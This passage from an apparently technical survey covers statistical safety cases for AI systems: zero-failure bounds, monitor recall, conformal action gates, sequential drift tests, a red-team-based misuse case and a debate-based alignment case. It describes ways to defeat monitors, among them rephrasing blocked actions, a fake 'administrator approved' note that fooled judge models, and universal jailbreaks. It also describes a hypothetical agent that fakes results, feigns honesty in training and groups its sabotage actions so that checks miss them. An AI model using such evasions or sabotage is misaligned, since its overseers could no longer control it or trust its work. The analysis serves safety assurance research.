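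Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number doesn't show how good the knowledge behind it is, so they label claims true, false or uncertain instead. A claim that rests directly on evidence counts as true only if either the evidence is clear, the source is trustworthy and the methods are sound, or people can control or check the claim well enough to assume it. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain, so is the conclusion. They would not accept an argument with any uncertainty left. They had not yet tried the method on a real case. For the coding agent, doubt about whether the planted changes resemble the real ones would make the top claim uncertain until somebody resolved the doubt.

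Subjective logic deals with only part of this objection. Its uncertainty depends on the amount of data, not on whether the data are relevant. If the company planted 10,000 changes instead of 200, the calculated uncertainty would almost vanish, but the planted changes might still not resemble the agent's own. Engineers have to add uncertainty for such doubts themselves, as Herd and Heinemann did for the cone detector.

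*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic to a complete argument. It assigns each step a separate opinion about how well the premises support the conclusion. The paper's example sets belief in each step to 0.95, so even total belief in all the evidence produces a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim. The method shows engineers where an argument loses confidence, but a version of Graydon and Holloway's complaint about dividing arguments applies to it. An engineer who spells out the same reasoning in more steps, with 0.95 for each, gets a lower result.

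### Correlated and duplicated evidence

Herd and Heinemann assume that windows are independent of one another. Consecutive frames of video rarely are, since a cone hidden behind a lorry is usually still hidden a moment later. If any two of $n$ results have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten frames are worth fewer than two. The 7,560 clean frames that restore belief to 0.95 may therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem. A camera taking 30 frames a second would record them in just over four minutes, perhaps on one easy stretch of road. Herd and Heinemann plan to model the correlation in later work. Until then, engineers could count drives or encounters instead of frames.

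Measurements can also share a source. Suppose two analysts each use the same 200 planted changes to assess the reviewers and the monitor, and each gets a belief of 0.970 and an uncertainty of 0.010. If software adds their results as though they were independent, uncertainty halves, although nobody has learned anything new. For dependent evidence, Herd and colleagues use averaging fusion, which leaves two identical opinions unchanged. They acknowledge that arguments often violate the assumption of independence, for example when several metrics depend on the same dataset or AI model. Someone has to notice the shared source before choosing the right way to combine the results.

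Sub-claims can be correlated as well. If two sub-claims each have 95% confidence and are independent, both are true with a probability of 90.25%. Without independence, Bloomfield and Rushby use a lower limit that holds for any correlation:

$$P(\text{all true}) \geq \max\left(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(C_i) - (n-1)\right)$$

$P(C_i)$ is the confidence in the $i$-th sub-claim. With two sub-claims at 95%, the lower limit on confidence that both are true is 90%, a small reduction. With 20 sub-claims at 95%, the limit is zero, and even if they are independent, the confidence that all are true is only 36%. Because such results are usually too low to be useful, Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend both calculations only for special cases.

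Double counting can make confidence too low as well as too high. A near miss may appear in a leading indicator on the day it happens and in the incident statistics a month later. Herd and Heinemann propose keeping the two kinds of indicator in separate sub-claims, so that the early one can trigger an immediate penalty and the later one can add to the long-term record. This makes the overlap visible but doesn't remove it if both sub-claims support the same parent claim. Their update deliberately uses each violation twice, once in the counts and once in the penalty. For whole arguments, Herd and colleagues mark an assumption as used after software has accounted for the doubt about it, so that the same doubt cannot reduce confidence again higher up in the argument.

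### Old evidence

Both cumulative fusion and Denney and Pai's formula give a result from last year the same weight as one from this morning. In their aircraft example, the 32 flight tests concerned a barrier that acted earlier than the one now in use, but they still make up most of the evidence. The CUBICS method has the same weakness, and Herd and colleagues warn that it can produce overconfident estimates if performance changes over time. A common remedy is to multiply the old counts by a factor $\lambda$, slightly below 1, before adding each new window:

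$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + r_{\text{new}} \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + s_{\text{new}}$$

With windows of ten frames and $\lambda = 0.99$, the record never holds the equivalent of more than about 1,000 frames. If no data arrive, the counts shrink and uncertainty grows, as it should when nobody has checked a claim recently. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting by time for this purpose, without specifying a rate. However, discounting also erases rare failures, so an accident that happens once in 100,000 frames would disappear from the record long before the next one.

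Gradual forgetting suits slow changes such as a sensor getting dirty. It doesn't suit a coding agent whose provider replaces the model overnight, because the next morning the record would still consist almost entirely of results from the old model. In that case it is better to start a new record and decide how much weight the old one deserves. The same decision arises when the company combines the planted changes with the audit of real ones:

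| Weight given to the 200 planted changes | Estimated share of harmful changes caught |
|---|---|
| Full | 96.3% |
| One tenth | 91.0% |
| None | 87.5% |

The audit covers only 40 changes, so ignoring the trial makes the estimate less precise. Giving the trial full weight makes the estimate more precise, but for the wrong mixture of changes. The right weight depends on how closely the planted changes resemble the agent's own, so no formula can determine which of these rows to use.

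## What a record of safe operation can prove

Operators often have no failures to count. If a coding agent has finished 1,000 tasks without an incident, the company will want to cite that record in its safety case. A short calculation gives the lowest failure rate the record can support, which is higher than the rates safety engineers usually want.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each of $n$ trials fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

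$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a thousand tasks without an incident support a failure rate of at most 0.3%. To support the figure of 2 harmful changes in 10,000 from the earlier examples, the company would need 15,000 changes with none harmful. A single harmful change would raise the 3 to about 4.7, so the company would need roughly 24,000 changes.

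The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe beforehand. The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that somebody notices every failure.

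### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of some aircraft equipment to occur less than once in a billion ($10^9$) flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The requirement is reasonable because, even with it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

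They reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the software, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run without failure thus has a 50:50 chance of surviving as long again, so reaching those odds for another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first. Stronger beliefs at the start would help, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from them rather than from testing. In one example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

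Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Testing would still take too long if they fixed bugs along the way. To show this, Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs whose failure rates fell with each bug removed, and assumed that the trend would continue until the programs reached the target. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

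They did find an exception for systems that face few demands, if testers can simulate those demands quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They write that faster computers had moved the limits, and that much of the doubt then shifts to the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right. With a language model, for example, a company could run a million simulated coding tasks in a few days, but no person could check a million results.

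### Four billion trials or two quintillion

The choice of formula can matter even more than the length of the test. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set a maximum failure probability for high-risk AI systems and that developers prove compliance by sampling. Their example uses a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. To calculate the sample size they recommend Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For a limit of $p$ and a perfect test record, the two methods require:

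| Method | Trials needed | For $p = 10^{-9}$ | Time at a million trials per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | $\ln(100)/p$ | 4.6 billion | 77 minutes |
| Hoeffding's inequality | $\ln(100)/(2p^2)$ | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 73,000 years |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one as variable as a coin toss. It doesn't take into account that results that are almost always "no failure" hardly vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and might force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. At one in a billion, it would rule out every model. Their method averages scores rather than counting failures, so the zero-failure bound isn't a direct replacement, but other bounds that account for low variation would require far fewer samples.

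Levy and Perl also mix units in their proposal. They compare the limit from aviation, which applies to an hour of operation, with the probability of an error on one input. A car camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one error in a billion images is about one in 28,000 hours. Butler and Finelli converted the limit for their ten-hour flight to $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input.

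### What silence from a monitor means

So far every failure has been visible. In operation, a company usually has a record of alarms instead, and a monitor misses some violations. If its recall is $r$, a run produces a true alarm with probability $pr$, so $n$ runs without an alarm give

$$pr \leq \frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq \frac{3}{rn}$$

For a million runs without an alarm:

| Monitor recall | 95% upper bound on violations |
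|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a million |
| 50% | 6 in a million |
| 10% | 30 in a million |
| Unknown | No useful bound |

The last row matters most in practice. A monitor that detects nothing raises no alarms, so if its recall could be zero, a million runs without an alarm could include a million violations.

Measuring a monitor's recall on a sample helps, but a small sample leaves the recall uncertain. Suppose a monitor caught 35 of 40 known violations. Using the observed recall of 87.5% gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 3.4 in a million, but 40 cases are too few to estimate the recall that precisely. If the company allows a 2.5% chance of error for the recall and another 2.5% for the violation rate, it can rely on a recall of only 73%, and the bound rises to 5 in a million. This bound also assumes that the 40 cases resemble the violations that occur in operation. The recall is zero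 for any kind of violation the monitor cannot recognise, so runs without an alarm give no evidence about how often that kind occurs. A newer model may also be harder to monitor than the one in the recall test.

It can even be a bad sign if the safeguards catch nothing. At the rates assumed earlier for the coding agent, they should catch about five harmful changes in every 500, and the chance of catching none is below 1%.

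The level of detail in the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A coarser log would show four failures but not the kind of each. Salako and Muhammad find that people who try to make cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still end up with dangerously optimistic claims.

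Salako and Muhammad also describe a problem that affects any monitor that can intervene. If the car brakes and no accident follows, nobody knows whether the braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, and Salako and Muhammad's method doesn't account for errors in that simulation. Similarly, when a monitor blocks a coding agent from deleting a folder, someone has to work out whether the deletion would have done any harm.

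### Building confidence from early safe operation

Since nobody can demonstrate a tiny failure rate before release, developers of self-driving cars start with a few vehicles and add more if those operate safely. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this practice can justify. They set a less demanding goal than Butler and Finelli did, estimating the probability of no mishap over a limited period, such as the next year, rather than a failure rate for all time.

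Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior that covers every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only the features of the prior that they can justify, then calculates the worst result that any prior with those features could give. Here the only feature is $P$, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap.

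Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. If the future period is $k$ times as long as the past one, the probability of no mishap is at least

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \; \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{\,1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden and common enough to show up soon. With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, it is a fault that had a 70% chance of staying hidden in the past and has only a 17% chance of staying hidden in the next period. Even then, the probability of no mishap is 94%. Bishop and colleagues calculate how large $P$ must be to give 95%:

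| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Required prior probability of no fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

A clean record adds a lot to a modest prior when the period being predicted is short, but almost nothing when that period is 100 times as long as the record. In that case, the assessor has to be 95% confident from the start.

The multiples measure use, not calendar time. With $k = 5$ and a fleet of constant size, two clean months justify ten more. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, a clean year justifies only about another year and a half, because the fleet drives more each month. A software company could reach its limit much faster. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks in a pilot month, the same calculation covers the next 5,000 tasks. The agent would complete those in two weeks if the company then gave it to ten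 times as many engineers.

All this depends on $P$. Bishop and colleagues say that $P$ usually comes from good development practice and extensive checking, and they give two examples of how wrong such confidence can be. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. They think a substantial $P$ is plausible for a very simple safety device but not for the software that drives a car in traffic. It is even less plausible for a large language model. With the coding agent, a company might defend a substantial $P$ for the few lines of code that check permissions.

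An assessor can relax the condition from no fault to a failure rate below some small limit. But the predicted failure rate then stays at that limit, however long the system runs without failing. With a limit of one in a thousand, the prediction would still be one in a thousand after a billion trials without a failure. Lowering the limit requires further testing or analysis.

The method also requires the system and its use to stay the same and the trials to be independent. Bishop and colleagues accept independence as an approximation when mishaps are rare. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case even slight correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. A single mishap also reduces the confidence to nothing. Bishop and colleagues defend this early in operation,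 when a mishap would be alarming, but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

Frequent updates are the greatest obstacle to relying on an AI system's record of safe operation. The old record would still count if people could be sure that a change made the system no worse, but they rarely can, and even a little doubt removes much of the record's value. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles without a fatality and then moves to a new city or gets new software. It needs about 69 million more miles, even though the assessor is 80% confident that it is now safer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example, with 90% confidence in the new setting and 200 clean scenarios there. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the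 old setting raises the final confidence from 84% to 90%. Confidence then levels off, because more old data cannot remove the doubt about whether the old data apply.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A live safety argument also raises the risk of false alarms, because people check the results repeatedly. The monthly indicator for planted changes has a false-alarm rate of only about 5% if the safeguards still miss 2%, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 43%. An ordinary 95% bound has the same weakness if someone recalculates it every day and acts the first time it looks bad.

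Sequential tests avoid this by controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A simple one for the planted changes keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each miss multiplies the score by 5 and each catch multiplies it by 0.918. These numbers compare a miss rate of 10% with the acceptable 2%: a miss is five times as likely at 10%, and a catch is 90/98 times as likely. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

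$$0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 0.918 \approx 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about scores of this kind, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The company can check after every planted change for years, raise the alarm at 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If the miss rate really has risen to 10% from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 40 planted changes on average.

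Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed more general tests from the same branch of mathematics. The user chooses a measure of harm, such as the error rate, and the test detects whether it has risen by more than a tolerated amount since release. The tests work for any model, without access to its internals or a guess about what kind of change to expect. They also don't raise an alarm over harmless changes, such as a chatbot's users switching from English to Spanish when the answers stay as good.

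The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that no harm has occurred, however, because the guarantee covers only false alarms. A test with very little data could miss a serious decline. A long good record can also delay detection. If the safeguards miss exactly 20 of the first 1,000 planted changes, the score in the example falls to about $10^{-22}$. If the miss rate then jumps to 10%, the score takes about 640 more planted changes to reach 20. Restarting the score every few months fixes this, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

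These tests also require knowing which results were errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the missing answers with estimates of the error, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses predictions to monitor risk while controlling the rate of false alarms. Combining predictions with a few expert judgements seems the most practical option for language models, since the experts can correct for a predictor that has started to miss too many errors.

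### A certificate for an agent's actions

Statistical methods can also set the threshold at which a monitor blocks an action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) presents a theorem about agents that use tools. An AI judge scores the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and a gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The theorem shows how to choose the threshold so that the average chance of letting through any violation in a task of at most $H$ steps is at most $\delta$.

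Ray divides the permitted risk equally between the steps, so the gate may miss a violation with probability at most $\delta/H$. If each of $H$ steps carries that risk, the total cannot exceed $H \times \delta/H = \delta$. To find the threshold, Ray uses conformal calibration. The company collects $n$ actions that it knows to be violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the $j$-th lowest score, where

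$$j = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. This works if a new violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With $n$ old scores there are $n+1$ possible places, and the gate misses the new violation only if it lands in one of the lowest $j$.

Suppose that the company accepts a 1% risk per task and that a task has up to 50 steps. The limit per step is $0.01/50 = 0.0002$. For $j$ to be at least 1, the company needs

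$$(n+1) \times 0.0002 \geq 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 4{,}999$$

With fewer examples, $j$ is zero and the gate must block everything. This satisfies the theorem, because a fully blocked agent can't do harm, but it also makes the agent useless. If 1% of the coding agent's changes are harmful, engineers would have to examine about half a million changes to find 5,000 real examples. With exactly 4,999, the threshold is the lowest score among the examples, so one violation that the judge scored as harmless could make the gate block most of the agent's legitimate work.

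The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected, but the company has only one. With 4,999 examples, there is a 5% chance that the gate's true miss rate is more than 3 in 5,000, three times the target (by the same zero-failure bound as before). At a miss rate of 3 in 5,000, the bound on the risk per task would be 3% instead of 1% for an agent that attempted a violation at every step. The theorem allows for such an agent, but most agents attempt far fewer violations.

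Ray offers a version that needs fewer calibration examples because it calibrates on complete tasks instead of single actions. It doesn't divide the risk by $H$, so 99 tasks are enough for a 1% limit. Someone has to label every step of those tasks, and the tasks must be representative as whole sequences.

Ray's experiments show that, with little data, a gate may have to block most or all ordinary instructions to get the certificate. Ray had 23 judges score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, and used half of them for calibration. At a 5% limit for a single step, the method needs 19 violations for calibration but had about 17, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At 10%, the gate that used Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions.

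### How exchangeability fails

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. If someone shuffled the new violation in with the old ones, nobody could pick it out better than by chance. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, and Ray's theorem needs it only for violations, not for ordinary actions, but a deployed agent can still easily break it.

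New users are the simplest case. If the company calibrates the gate on its own engineers' tasks and then lets in contractors, the agent may leak clients' code, a kind of violation that was not among the 4,999 examples. The judge might give all such leaks low scores. Calibrating on planted violations can cause the same problem.

The gate can also change what the agent does next. A blocked agent may give up, or it may try the same thing in different words until it gets through. Ray proves that recordings made without a gate cannot distinguish these two kinds of agent, even though the second needs much more blocking to stay safe. In 389 paired tasks with and without a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For a more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later actions,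 though ordinary variation between runs might account for some of them. A company could avoid most of the problem by ending the task at the first block and handing it to a person. Calibration on complete tasks run without a gate would then still apply, but engineers would have many unfinished tasks to deal with.

An adversary who adapts to the gate does the most damage. Ray added a short note to the malicious instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, the bound on the risk per task becomes

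$$\min(1,\; \delta + H\eta)$$

With 50 steps, an $\eta$ of just 2 percentage points makes this 100%, so the certificate is worthless. The company can restore the 1% limit with a stricter threshold only if it can prove that every attack of the permitted size raises the miss rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

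## Safety arguments for frontier AI that are built to be updated

If attackers adapt to safeguards, a developer can expect some attackers to get through after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might plan for this. In its example, hired testers keep attacking the safeguards for as long as an AI assistant is in use, and a statistical model turns their results into an estimate of risk. The developer and its numbers are invented, but the plan is detailed enough to show which parts of the argument would actually update.

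### The claims of the misuse case

Without safeguards, the assistant in the example could give real help to someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low, rather than that the assistant is too weak to give such help. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers (AI models that flag harmful text), checks users' identities, bans accounts, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

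The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for instance, in deaths per year. The table lists, in simplified form, the claims that support this one. The first two columns come from Clymer and colleagues. The third, added here, lists observations that would count against each claim.

| Claim | Main support | Live evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
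| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route. | Experts' reading of capability tests | The assistant gives serious help by another route. |
| The tests do not underestimate risk over the coming month. | Red-team results and the uplift model | Outsiders get past the safeguards much faster than the testers did. |
| The estimated risk is below the threshold. | The latest result of the uplift model | A new estimate is above it. |
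| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. | Its written policy | A correction, or a practice drill, takes longer. |
| The safeguards stay in place. | Its written policy, and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove them | Logs show that a classifier was off. |

A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Two of the five claims depend mainly on the developer's promise to follow its own policy. That promise is weak support until the developer has had to keep it.

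### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Each member of a red team, a group paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to as many requests as possible. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and records the time spent. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

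Most of the choices make the safeguards look weaker than they are, so the safety argument errs on the side of caution. The testers are more skilled than a typical novice, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. They may start with the easiest requests, while a real novice would need answers in a particular order. If a tester does something that would get an account banned, the developer leaves the account open and adds the time a novice would lose getting a new one. A separate team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

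One choice could make the safeguards look stronger in the test than they are. During the test, the developer patches the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. In real use, it patches them only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues justify the difference with an expert judgement that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. That judgement would be wrong if a novice could collect fifty answers in an afternoon and work through them over the next month.

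### Turning effort into added risk

The uplift model estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would have happened anyway. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected harm from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time $t$ on it, and $f(t)$ describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The uplift is the difference between $R$ with the safeguarded assistant and $R$ with no assistant.

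The safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time. Suppose that a novice with an unguarded assistant would make $Q$ requests a day, and that getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$. Then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but makes it later, and many novices give up first.

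In an example with invented numbers, each day of useful work requires a second day of getting past the safeguards, so 60 days with the guarded assistant achieve as much as 30 days with an unguarded one. The example also assumes that 15 days of useful work achieve nothing.

| Time the novice spends | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
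|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 25% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.225% | 2.2% | 0.45% |

With 20 attempts a year, the guarded assistant adds 0.045 successes a year, or one every 22 years. The unguarded assistant would add about one every two and a half years.

Only one of the seven inputs, $E(r)$, comes fairly directly from measurement. Experts estimate $Q$ and $p_{\text{unguarded}}$ with the help of capability tests. The other four (the number of attempts, the harm from each success, the time novices will spend and their chances of success without the assistant) are expert judgements. If there are ten times as many attempts as the experts think, the risk is ten times as high as estimated, and red-teaming would not reveal the error.

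Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is more helpful than no model. Their argument is easier to accept for comparisons than for absolute figures. If the testers in the invented example found a trick that removed all the extra time, the uplift would become nearly nine times as large, whatever the values of $a$ and $D$, because both cancel out of the ratio. The model is therefore much more reliable for showing that the risk has jumped since release than for showing that it is below a fixed threshold, which is what's needed to support the top claim.

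The formula also assumes that novices keep using the assistant however long the safeguards delay them. If the delay is long enough, their estimated chance of success falls below the estimate for novices with no assistant, and the assistant appears to make the world safer. A developer would need to correct the formula so that the estimate with safeguards never falls below the one without an assistant, because a real novice would stop using the assistant.

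### The continuing signal and the one-month response

After release, the red team keeps working and may now search the internet for other people's jailbreaks or buy them, as a novice could. When it finds a faster way past the safeguards, $E(r)$ falls and the developer recalculates the risk. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the paper it helped produce, describes this as a continuous signal of risk, which could come from repeated evaluations or a bounty programme for jailbreaks.

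The signal thus comes mainly from attacks that the developer pays for, not from records of what users do. This is a sensible way around the problem of silent monitors, because the developer can learn that a safeguard has weakened without catching a criminal who is exploiting it. It fails if an attacker finds a method and keeps it secret, and the red team never discovers it. The signal also updates only one of the seven inputs. If a news story doubled the number of people making attempts, the estimate would stay the same until an expert changed $a$ by hand.

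The developer promises to respond within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer everything as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, novices already partway through an attempt sped up, others had the jailbreak's full benefit from the start, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary.

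The comparison leaves out the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. What the developer needs is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{threshold}}$$

so with these numbers it has two months to find out. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not affect how many people make attempts. This is doubtful for a method that spreads on social media, and extra attempts would bring the crossing forward. Nor does the approach suit every kind of harm. It depends on the attempt taking weeks or months, and Clymer and colleagues leave threats that need only a few days, or only a few answers, as an open problem.

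### An agent that has to keep learning to stay honest

Clymer and colleagues' plan updates an estimate and the safeguards around the assistant. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) has the developer keep training the AI system itself. The system is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company, and it might sabotage research, for example by faking results. Because its answers may be too hard for people to check, two copies of the model debate each answer during training, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. Training rewards the winning side, and if the debate rules are right, each side does best by being honest.

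The agent runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. A second version of the model examines each paper in several debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Four claims support the conclusion that this is safe. In the table, $\varepsilon'$ is the largest acceptable share of wrong answers after training, and $\varepsilon$ is the slightly larger share that the developer can accept in use. The second and third columns give examples of how live evidence could refute each claim and how the developer could miss that evidence.

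| Claim | Live evidence against it | How the company could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can. | After extra training, its opponent starts to win much more often. | The opponent, a copy of the same model, holds back the same arguments. |
| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases. | Researchers repeat the agent's experiments and find more wrong results than this. | People can repeat only the easier work. |
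| Continued training keeps the share below $\varepsilon$. | The error rate in repeated experiments rises, or retraining falls behind schedule. | The judge does not recognise the new errors. |
| At this error rate, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm. | A few bad actions produce a seriously misleading paper, or information survives a reset. | The false result comes to light years later. |

Only the third claim depends on live updating. A model that seemed honest in training might have been pretending, or might behave differently on unfamiliar tasks. In the sketch, the developer puts every action in deployment through a debate and retrains the model at regular intervals, so that honesty continues to be rewarded. But the retraining relies on the same judge as the original training, so it can correct errors that the judge recognises but not errors that the judge finds convincing.

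The fourth claim therefore has to tolerate some errors, which it can do only in some settings. Let $\rho$ be the most damage a single decision can do, and $k$ the number of decisions the model makes between rounds of training. The setting is low-stakes when $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at risk. For example, if the worst possible decision costs $1,000 and the model is retrained after every 100 decisions, the damage before the next correction is at most $100,000. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think that the sealed data centre could qualify as low-stakes. An agent that controls a power grid would not, because one decision could be a disaster and retraining would come too late.

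They propose to support the fourth claim by comparing the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take with the number it would need for successful sabotage. Suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, that one in 1,000 is bad, and that sabotage needs ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in 10 million will have ten or more. But the average would be the same if every tenth run had ten bad actions and the others had none. An agent trying to sabotage research would have good reason to group its bad actions this way, so the company needs a limit on bad actions in each run, not just on average.

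Continued training can also weaken the safety argument it is meant to protect. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may become more capable as it learns, and might then need fewer bad actions to do serious harm. A company would have to repeat its analysis of the fourth claim as the training that the third claim relies on changed the model.

They say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. The first claim requires showing that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to show this. Experiments have found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, but the benefit has not carried over to settings where the debaters have no such information. The sketch also departs from normal practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn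 During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, and the released model learns nothing from its conversations.

### RobotCorp and the three-month window

A model that changes every few hours would be a serious problem for most safety arguments. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take the more usual view that a change suspends the agent's permissions until someone has tested it again, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their example, published in August 2026, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products.

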